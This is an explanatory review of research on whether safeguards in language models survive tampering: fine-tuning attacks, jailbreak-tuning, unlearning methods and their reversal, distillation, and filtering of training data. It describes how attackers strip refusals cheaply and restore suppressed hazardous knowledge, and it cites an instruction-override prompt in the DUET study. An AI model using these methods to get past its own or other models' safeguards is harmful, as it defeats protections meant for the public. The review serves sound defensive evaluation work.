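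TAR reduced the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama model, but the protected model scored only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, against about 45 percent for the undefended one. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the score rose only to 24 percent when another language model graded the answers and allowed for this. The cap also has a weakness, because it is relative to each model's own starting score. A tampered copy of the TAR model needed only about 16 percent to pass, so it could count as a successful attack while being much less useful than an ordinary Llama model.

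The size of TAR's benefit also depends on which model grades the replies. Hossain and colleagues repeated the scoring with a smaller model trained for the purpose. It gave the TAR model an average of 0.41 across the malicious attacks and the undefended model 0.76, a much larger gap than the one between their worst-case scores. And because TamperBench measures how readily a model answers harmful requests, it doesn't directly test the stronger claim that TAR can withhold knowledge of a subject.

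Only one of the other four defended models did noticeably better than the undefended model. Its defence, contrastive representation learning (CRL), extends circuit breaking. After harmless customisation, the CRL model's harmfulness averaged 0.26, against 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85. CRL therefore seems to offer some protection against accidentally weakening the safeguard, but almost none against deliberate attempts to remove it.

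### Rebuilt defences and larger models

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR and CRL, and applied each to three models using the settings from the original papers. None resisted the full set of attacks while preserving general ability. Four of them, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD (Self-Degraded Defense), left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The rebuilt TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. SEAM, which has a similar aim to SDD, was not among the seven.

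The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, badly damaged the Llama models. Their MMLU-Pro scores fell from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent, but average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. When Hossain and colleagues trained a model on the same mix of data without CTRL's selection process, it deteriorated in the same way. The settings or the data may therefore have caused the damage seen with CTRL, and CTRL might do better with different ones.

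To give the defences a better chance, the researchers tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a deliberately weakened attack. Under that attack, the tuned Booster reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The tuned TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences.

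Several of these defences were designed for weaker threats, so their original results may well be correct. But those results are not evidence that the defences would stop someone who has the weights and can attack as often as they like.

It is less clear how far these findings apply to the largest open models, which have many times more weights than any of the 21. Hossain and colleagues ran a few attacks on bigger models and found no sign that size alone protects them. After the same kind of harmful fine-tuning, the score was 0.93 for a Llama model with 70 billion weights and 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. For Qwen3, it was 0.86 with 32 billion weights and 0.81 with 8 billion. A second kind of attack produced almost the same score on both Qwen3 models.

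However, neither of the larger models had an added defence, so these experiments don't show how model size affects defences. A defence might work better in a larger model, which has more room to separate harmful knowledge from the rest, or it might be harder to train. Models with equal scores can also pose different levels of danger, because a larger model has more harmful knowledge to reveal once it complies.

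TamperBench also leaves out models that never learned the dangerous material. Its results cover methods that train a model to refuse and then try to make the refusals last.

### Newer models and lower prices

The most effective attack in TamperBench came from earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to be especially susceptible to particular jailbreak prompts. They attacked closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through the companies' fine-tuning services. The most severe version consistently brought harmfulness close to the maximum StrongREJECT score.

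The attacks took little money or time. On closed models, a fine-tuning job cost about $50 on average and took one and a half to four hours. On open-weight models, a job took about 15 minutes on high-end chips. Producing a version of GPT-4.1 that would help with anything took ten minutes of an engineer's time and less than an hour in total. The tampered models mostly kept their general knowledge. Of the four OpenAI models tested on MMLU, only GPT-4.1 mini's score dropped much.

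In several cases, the newer models appeared more vulnerable than the older ones. For example, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash. If this is a general trend, it is worrying, because ordinary progress in AI would not fix the problem and might make it worse. But the evidence comes from only a few models, which differ in many ways besides age, and mostly from one set of harmful training data. TamperBench can't settle the question either, because the worst-case scores of its undefended 7- and 8-billion-weight models were so close together near the top of the scale that there was little room for a trend to appear.

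Murphy and colleagues also point out that StrongREJECT doesn't check whether a harmful answer is correct or complete. If nearly every model can be made to comply with harmful requests, how much each one can do matters more than whether it complies. Public tests can't easily measure this, because a detailed test of dangerous skills could serve as a guide for criminals.

In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues found that models defended with TAR or SEAM can still yield harmful knowledge without further training. Attack success rates rose from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, since users who run a model themselves can manipulate it in ways that take fewer resources.

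### Why inventors and outsiders get different results

Casper and colleagues found that defences perform much worse in outside tests than papers on them claim. These papers often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in outside tests the best defences withstand only several hundred steps.

These figures are not directly comparable, because one step usually uses many examples. At 20 examples per step, 10,000 examples would take only 500 steps. Hossain and colleagues quote both figures as numbers of steps, which makes the gap look wider than the original wording supports. The figures for TAR are directly comparable because both count steps. Its inventors had claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps, and Qi and colleagues broke it with runs of at most 1,000.

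Part of the explanation is that an outsider needs to find only one working attack, while developers can use only a few of the possible attacks to build and test the defence. If the test attacks resemble the ones used to build it, the results will make the defence look stronger than it is.

Outsiders can also study how a defence works and design an attack specifically to defeat it. Qi and colleagues argue that any claim of security should be tested against such attacks. They compare this with research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. Leading conferences in that field have published many defences that failed after slight changes to the attack, and still regularly publish them.

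Researchers have not agreed on how to measure resistance. They may count steps, tokens, computation or human effort, and a defence can look strong by one measure and weak by another. Casper and colleagues warn that, without common tests, developers may have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in the developers' own evaluations.

Even a defence that worked as well as its inventors claim might delay an attacker only briefly, because thousands of fine-tuning steps cost only tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues add that methods that withstand several rounds of fine-tuning tend to make the model lose a lot of general knowledge and fluency.

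Model developers rarely publish tests of this kind. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

### Altered models in circulation

People outside research also remove safeguards, and many publish the resulting models. In July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article on the news site Transformer (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

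The figure depends on how uploaders label their models, and it may include several versions of the same one. It doesn't measure misuse, and the developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply "turns a model into an answering machine". The figure also doesn't show how many of the original models had any special protection against tampering, so it is evidence that ordinary refusals don't last once weights are public, not a test of methods like TAR.

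Some of the altered models are capable enough to pose a risk. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after Anthropic removed its safeguards. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledged that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but considered it different to offer everyone models with the safeguards already removed.

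Hugging Face's rules ban models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. It is less clear whether they cover a model that merely no longer refuses requests. In early October, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive cyber operations. In November, another version from the same creator, also without its safeguards, was still on the site for users who accepted its conditions.

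## Does unlearning remove a capability or only hide it?

Removing a model's refusals exposes only what it already knows, so a safeguard that removed the dangerous knowledge would be much harder to undo. Unlearning aims to do this, and current methods can lower a model's score on hazardous questions almost to chance. In most tests, however, the knowledge was still in the weights, and a little further training brought it back.

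### Running training backwards

Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to the text in its training data. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, lowers that probability for a set of forget-domain texts, $\mathcal{D}_f$. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. This is the usual prediction loss with its sign reversed, and it should roughly undo the effect of training on those texts.

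Training on this loss is unstable because the logarithm has no lowest value. Cutting a probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 1 to one in a thousand, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model's general ability quickly fell to zero and it began to write gibberish. Deng and colleagues had earlier seen the same instability in image classifiers.

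One remedy is to add a retain loss, as the defences against fine-tuning do. The combination is called gradient difference. Zhang and colleagues also changed the forget loss itself. Their method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the model's current probability for a text with the probability that the original model, $\pi_{ref}$, gave it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}.$$

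The 1 inside the logarithm stops the loss from falling below zero. The NPO gradient for each text is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1. If $\beta$ is 1, the multiplier drops to 0.18 when the text has a tenth of its original probability, and to 0.02 when it has a hundredth. Training therefore slows down on texts the model already predicts badly.

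Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on a model that had learned the biographies of 200 invented authors. Earlier methods struggled to make it forget 10 percent of the authors without damaging its other abilities. NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when the model had to forget half of them or more.

### Redirecting activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities. It is the later form of the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. Their first version pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice, which they found by comparing prompts that called the model a novice with prompts that called it an expert. RMU uses a random direction. Its loss is

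$$\mathcal{L}_{RMU}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\Big[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\Big[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\|h_\theta(t) - h_{ref}(t)\|^2\Big].$$

Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the list of activations at a chosen layer for the token $t$, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$. The first part moves the activations for forget-domain text towards $c\,u$, where $u$ is a fixed random vector and $c$ scales it to a chosen size. The second part keeps the activations for ordinary text, $\mathcal{D}_r$, close to the original model's activations, $h_{ref}(t)$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this part.

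In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that RMU models are very sensitive to particular keywords. Once a hazardous term appears, the activations for everything after it are distorted and the model writes nonsense.

Unlearning counts as successful on these benchmarks if the model's WMDP-Bio score falls to about 25 percent, the level of guessing, and its MMLU score changes little. RMU does well by that standard. Łucki and colleagues measured Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, at 64.4 percent on WMDP-Bio and 58.1 percent on MMLU. The RMU version scored 29.9 and 57.1 percent. Their own NPO version scored 29.5 percent on WMDP-Bio but lost more general knowledge, scoring 52.1 percent on MMLU.

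They also made a third version using ordinary safety training, which taught the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. It scored 27.9 percent on WMDP-Bio, lower than either unlearned model, although nobody claims that such training removes knowledge. A model that scores near chance may therefore still have all the answers.

### Unrelated facts that return together

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a strict definition of removal. It applies to questions nobody could answer from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should not depend on which year is correct. Formally, $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$, where $Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which here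 measures how much the weights reveal about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they devised a test that approximates it. They made the model unlearn a set of largely unrelated facts, fine-tuned it on four fifths of them, and then asked it about the remaining fifth.

Suppose the model has unlearned the year Pac-Man came out and the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. Reteaching it the first date through fine-tuning gives it no information about the second. If it can then answer both questions, the second date must have been in its weights all along, and the fine-tuning only reversed a general tendency not to use such facts. This test avoids a weakness of simpler relearning tests, whose fine-tuning data may contain the answers or strong hints to them.

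Three of their four sets of facts came from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and WMDP questions. Many WMDP questions overlap, so they cut the 3,260 on biology and computer security to 785. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They tuned each method so that accuracy in the retain domain fell by no more than 5 percent. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others.

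The reported recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. It was at least 88 percent for every method and every set of pretrained facts. The rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived unlearning because it includes correct guesses, but most of the knowledge did survive. If the original model scored 65 percent, for example, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean that the unlearned model scored 57 percent and had about 80 percent of the original model's margin above chance.

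The unlearned dates came back even when RMU was made strong enough to reduce retain-domain accuracy to 25 percent. The RMU model released by Li and colleagues also regained most of the accuracy lost in unlearning.

The fourth set of facts, made-up birthdays for made-up people that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning, gave a different result. The birthdays came back after RMU, but after gradient difference or training on wrong answers the recovery rate was below 35 percent, not far above what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored less deeply and are easier to erase. Popular tests of unlearning, including the one with 200 invented authors, also teach their facts by fine-tuning, so they may make the methods look better than they are. However, the evidence comes from a single set of birthdays. The birthdays did come back in an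 earlier version of the paper, but that set had included a few names twice with different dates.

As a check on the test, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent after the same fine-tuning, so learning some birthdays doesn't teach a model the others.

Failing to recover facts doesn't prove that they are gone. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so uncovering some would not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case by training a model to withhold some birthdays while still giving others. Fine-tuning quickly raised its accuracy on the withheld birthdays from 35 to 83 percent. They could not apply the test to skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill actually teaches the others.

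### Recovery with almost no data

Łucki and colleagues used attacks that could not have taught the models much. Fine-tuning on ten texts from the retain set, which covers general biology, raised the RMU model from 29.9 to 61.6 percent on WMDP-Bio and the NPO model to 52.7 percent. MMLU scores fell by less than two points. With 1,000 such texts, all the models recovered fully.

Other attacks involved no training. Cancelling a particular direction in the activations at each layer brought the RMU model to 64.7 percent, slightly above the original model's score. This changed none of the weights and gave the model no new information, so the answers must already have been in the model. Disabling 0.9 percent of the weights raised the score to 54.0 percent.

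These results also show how early tests went wrong. Li and colleagues had searched automatically for prompts that would make an unlearned model answer hazardous questions. The search found none in 2,500 steps, although it had needed fewer than 50 on the original model. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to the way RMU works and found an opening text that raised the score on the full test to 53.9 percent. Reading answers directly from the activations at each layer did little better than chance on the same RMU model, much like Li and colleagues' linear probes.

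NPO resisted most of these attacks better than RMU. In the main comparison, only fine-tuning on larger sets of texts raised its score above 47.4 percent. Łucki and colleagues took this as a sign of deeper unlearning, though the NPO model had also lost more of its general ability. They also noted that recovering the score doesn't always make a model a usable assistant, since the opening texts that worked best on the RMU model often restored its ability to pick the right option but not to hold a conversation.

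### Eight methods under tampering

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods for suppressing biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They included RepNoise, circuit breaking, TAR, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), PullBack & proJect (PB&J), and a version of RMU with latent adversarial training, in which the model also has to withstand disturbances to its activations.

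Each model faced five attacks that used only prompts and six that changed its activations or weights. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The table gives percentages of correct answers, except for MT-Bench, which is scored out of ten.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
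| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 63 | 7.8 |

Tampering undid seven of the eight methods almost completely. For six of them, a single fine-tuning step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR resisted the tampering, but its model could barely write fluent text. The independent tests of TAR had also already recovered most of the knowledge with longer runs.

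The prompt attacks were much less successful, so unlearning may be more useful for a model that stays on its developer's computers. But the margin of safety is uncertain because these attacks were not designed for specific unlearning methods, and the one that Łucki and colleagues adapted to RMU did far better. In 64 of 65 model versions, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models can use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what an unforeseen prompt might extract.

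### Accidental recovery through compression

Ten texts on general biology can restore dangerous knowledge, so accidental tampering is a risk for unlearned models too. Compression could also restore it by accident. People often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it will run on cheaper hardware. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values.

Suppose those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.48 to 0.52. Both numbers round to 0.5, so quantization erases the change. With 8 bits, the same range has 256 values about 0.006 apart, so the two weights remain different. *KUDA* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, describes earlier experiments in which quantization removed the changes in this way and brought the knowledge back. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) points out that recovering knowledge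 this way requires no special prompts and no further training on the forgotten material.

Larger changes to the weights should survive rounding better, but they can also do more damage. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), gradient ascent reduced a Llama-2 model's general ability to about zero, so the model appeared to forget almost completely, even after 4-bit compression.

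This weakness now looks fixable. The method in *KUDA* kept WMDP performance about as low after 4-bit and 8-bit compression as before, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that neither compression nor fine-tuning on 282 harmless documents had any real effect on a Llama model that had unlearned WMDP-Bio material with its method. Fine-tuning on text from the domain to be forgotten was still the strongest attack against every method *RepSelect* compared, so withstanding compression is much easier than withstanding deliberate relearning.

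### Why the knowledge survives

Unlearning starts from weights that already encode the subject, and training can reach a low forget-domain score by changing how the model uses that knowledge without removing it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations before and after unlearning. They were almost the same for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the output. The model apparently processed the sensitive text as before and then avoided the answer. RMU changes earlier layers, so this pattern can't explain every case.

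*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a different account of why relearning can undo unlearning. Activations vary a lot along a few directions, the dominant components, and only a little along many others, the minor components. Most unlearning methods separate text in the domain to be forgotten from other text along the dominant components, and relearning easily reverses those changes. Changes along the minor components mostly lasted through an attack, so the paper proposes a method that alters both.

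According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, NPO leaves a model in a narrow dip in the loss, where a small change to the weights can reverse the unlearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) tries to find a wider dip. At each step, it looks for the small change to the weights that would best restore the unlearned knowledge, and trains the model to withstand it.

### Copying the model into a fresh network

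The main response to these failures is to discard the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by showing why changing the old weights may never be enough. They trained a small language model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and then aimed to remove its Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on the English alone to show what complete removal would look like.

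This comparison matters because any model can learn a subject from enough data. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) likewise recommends comparing an unlearned model with one that never saw the forgotten material, using the same amount of fine-tuning for both. If the unlearned model learns the material faster, it probably kept some of that knowledge.

Lee and colleagues then trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only one on both English and Korean text. The outputs became almost identical, so the model behaved almost as if it had unlearned Korean perfectly. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A network with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The same thing happened with a 300-million-weight model trained to forget multiplication and division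 but keep addition and subtraction. The outputs were the same in each case, so the remaining capability must have come from the old weights.

In practice, a developer has no perfectly ignorant model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore unlearned the subject by an ordinary method and used the result as the teacher for a random network. The student's training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

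$$D_{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_w p_T(w)\,\log\frac{p_T(w)}{p_S(w)},$$

where $p_T(w)$ and $p_S(w)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to $w$ as the next token. The divergence is zero when the two agree on every token. One of the unlearning methods trains the teacher to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads Korean. Its outputs then contain nothing from which the student could learn the language, even though the knowledge is still in the teacher's weights.

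The attacks lasted 500 steps, and Lee and colleagues took the worst result at each point across ten learning rates. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some were almost as slow as models trained without the forbidden material. Distillation helped less with arithmetic after RMU, where the teacher was already poor, with only 62 percent accuracy on the sums it was meant to keep.

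The Korean attack used about 8 million tokens, less than 1 percent of the Korean text in the original training, so it provides little evidence about an attacker with much more data. Distillation also can't make a model harder to teach than one that never learned the subject.

### A cheaper version and its cost

Training a new network from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues looked for a compromise in a method called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned network and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

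$$\theta_{perturbed} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{suppressed} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta_{suppressed}$ is the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.212. At $\alpha = 0$ the weights are unchanged. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, nothing of the old network remains. More damage gave more resistance to relearning but required more distillation to restore the ordinary abilities.

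At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to attack of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it. In the same tests, SAM and RepNoise weakened considerably under longer attacks.

The comparison overstates the saving because it counts only training steps, although each distillation step also has to run the teacher, and because it leaves out training the original model. A developer starting from scratch would use 160 to 180 percent of one training run to produce the original and its replacement, compared with 100 percent for a single run on filtered data. UNDO makes more sense when the model already exists or when reliable filtering isn't possible. It would add relatively little compute for developers who already distil large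 models into smaller ones, since they could unlearn the dangerous material before distilling.

The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, and tested it against seven kinds of relearning attack. UNDO made both RMU and an entropy-based method more resistant on the biology and computer security questions. But it lowered MMLU scores by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability.

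Lee and colleagues blame their WMDP results on too little distillation. Those experiments used 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of the 2 trillion in Gemma's pretraining. With so little distillation to repair it, the model could tolerate only mild damage. At $\alpha = 0.25$, its MMLU score fell from 55 to 49 percent. At 0.6, the setting used in the main comparisons on Korean and arithmetic, it fell to 25 percent, which is chance level. The small models had needed between 20 and 35 percent of their original training data to recover at that setting. The same share for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used.

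Their explanation is plausible, but more computation may not be enough. Korean and English are easy to tell apart, while dangerous virology shares most of its concepts with ordinary biology. A student that learns ordinary biology well may need little extra training to learn the dangerous virology.

*DUET* (2026), a more recent paper on distillation, tests resistance to prompting but not to fine-tuning, which is harder to withstand. It trains a model to copy the answers of a teacher instructed to withhold a subject, in this case the Harry Potter books. A prompt telling the teacher to ignore its instructions raised its score on the forbidden questions from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the unrestricted model's 40. The same prompt raised the distilled model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. Distillation therefore made the restriction much harder to undo with this prompt.

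## Does leaving knowledge out of the training data last longer?

In Lee and colleagues' distillation experiments, the networks that had never seen a subject were the slowest to learn it. With data filtering, the developer aims to produce such a network by removing text on a dangerous subject before pretraining. The finished model should then have no hidden knowledge to restore.

In direct comparisons, filtering the training data has mostly outlasted unlearning and circuit breaking, by a factor of 1.5 to more than ten. But where researchers have given a cost for undoing the filtering, the computation came to less than $100.

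### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues had about 410 million web documents to filter, so most of the checking had to use very little compute. They started from 24,453 scientific papers that Li and colleagues had collected on the subjects in WMDP-Bio. A language model went through about 15,000 of these, listed technical terms that rarely occur in general text, then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The final list had 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total, went straight into the training data.

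A keyword list can't distinguish a paper on making a virus more infectious from a leaflet on vaccination. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to flag, but 56 percent of those it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues therefore added a second stage, a small model that classifies flagged documents by subject. They set it to reject a document if any part had more than about a 1 percent chance of being about the dangerous subject. Building and running both stages took at most 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model.

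They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a final stage of pretraining, included more science and more examples of questions and instructions. They filtered one model's data with the keyword list alone, which removed 8.4 percent of documents from the first stage and 9.4 percent from the last. For another model, they added the classifier in the last stage, which lowered the share removed there to 5.0 percent. They replaced the removed documents with other text, so every model trained on the same number of tokens.

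The table gives percentages of correct answers. Guessing scores 25 percent on the first three rows.

| Test | No filter | Keyword list only | Classifier added in last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, stricter multiple-choice set | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer rated alone | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

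Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. When the models rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice set, their margin above chance was at least half the unfiltered model's, perhaps because seeing all four options still gives some clues. Practising on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both the filtered and unfiltered models by about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

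The unfiltered model was weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50 percent on the ordinary version of WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of their budget on filtered models. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can remove a modest amount of knowledge, but a stronger model would have had more to remove.

### What 10,000 steps amount to

The main attack fine-tuned each model on two passes through the papers on the dangerous subject, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs changed all the weights and two used adapters. The longest earlier attack that O'Brien and colleagues found on biology safeguards in a model of at least a billion weights ran for 3,000 steps.

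The filtered models resisted attacks better than unfiltered ones protected by circuit breaking, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over such methods. The filtered models did worse in only one comparison, when the attack directly disturbed a model's activations. This attack was surprisingly effective at raising their multiple-choice scores, though not their scores when they rated each answer separately. Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack.

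Training takes roughly 6 operations per weight per token, so we can compare the attack with the original training:

$$\frac{6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (305 \times 10^{6})}{6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (550 \times 10^{9})} = \frac{1.3 \times 10^{19}}{2.3 \times 10^{22}} \approx 0.06\%.$$

O'Brien and colleagues say their models resist this attack, which would mean that full recovery takes more than this share. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) instead read the same experiment as showing that 305 million tokens are enough to recover the lost performance.

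Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the runs that changed all the weights took close to 10 hours on a single H200 chip, or about $50 at $5 an hour, and conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The time is plausible, because at the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured in pretraining, the attack would take one chip about nine hours. The original training took more than 15,000 chip-hours, or about $78,000 at the same rate.

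Data may cost an attacker more than computing power does. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 making the WMDP datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars. They add that nobody knows how the effort put into such data relates to how well it works. For their own attack, they used papers from PubMed, a public database, so the hard part was knowing which papers to choose.

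O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model falsehoods, as well as filtering out the real information. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers in two ways, one with errors that a layperson wouldn't notice and one that changed the content radically. Adding these documents to the last stage of pretraining gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the model's score on the dangerous subject. They suspect that text resembling biology made the model better at exploiting clues in the questions.

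### Filtering single tokens

Filtering training data by document discards a lot of harmless text and leaves many short passages on the unwanted topic in place. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests filtering on medical knowledge because its models were too small to show truly dangerous abilities. About 77 percent of the documents in its training data contained at least one medical token, but a document classifier marked only 18 percent as medical. Only about half of the tokens in those marked documents were medical.

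Models can learn from such passages. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

Medical tokens were filtered in two ways. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is never trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a neutral marker, so the model doesn't see it. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model can still learn something about the medical words from the surrounding text.

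Nobody has hand-labelled billions of tokens, so Rathi and Radford produced the labels in steps:

1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many separate features, and found 600 features that responded to medical subjects.
2. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features strongly.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one feature, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
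4. They trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and ran it over all the training data.

The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" might be a medical term or a computer security term. Its labels still differed from about 11 percent of those from the first three steps.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Their scores outside medicine changed little, apart from a slight loss in biology. On open-ended health questions, the token-filtered models were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one of them described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10 °C.

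### How to read a 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford report that token removal slowed the largest model's progress in medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. To calculate this "compute slowdown", they trained a series of unfiltered models and plotted their loss on medical text against the computation $C_b$ used to train them. The points lie close to a curve

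$$L_b = k\,C_b^{-\alpha},$$

where $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. Suppose a filtered model uses computation $C_f$ and ends with a medical loss of $L_f$. An unfiltered model would reach that same loss with computation

$$C_b^{*} = \left(\frac{k}{L_f}\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \text{and the slowdown is} \qquad \frac{C_f}{C_b^{*}}.$$

The paper's appendix inverts this ratio, which would give 1/7,000. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation.

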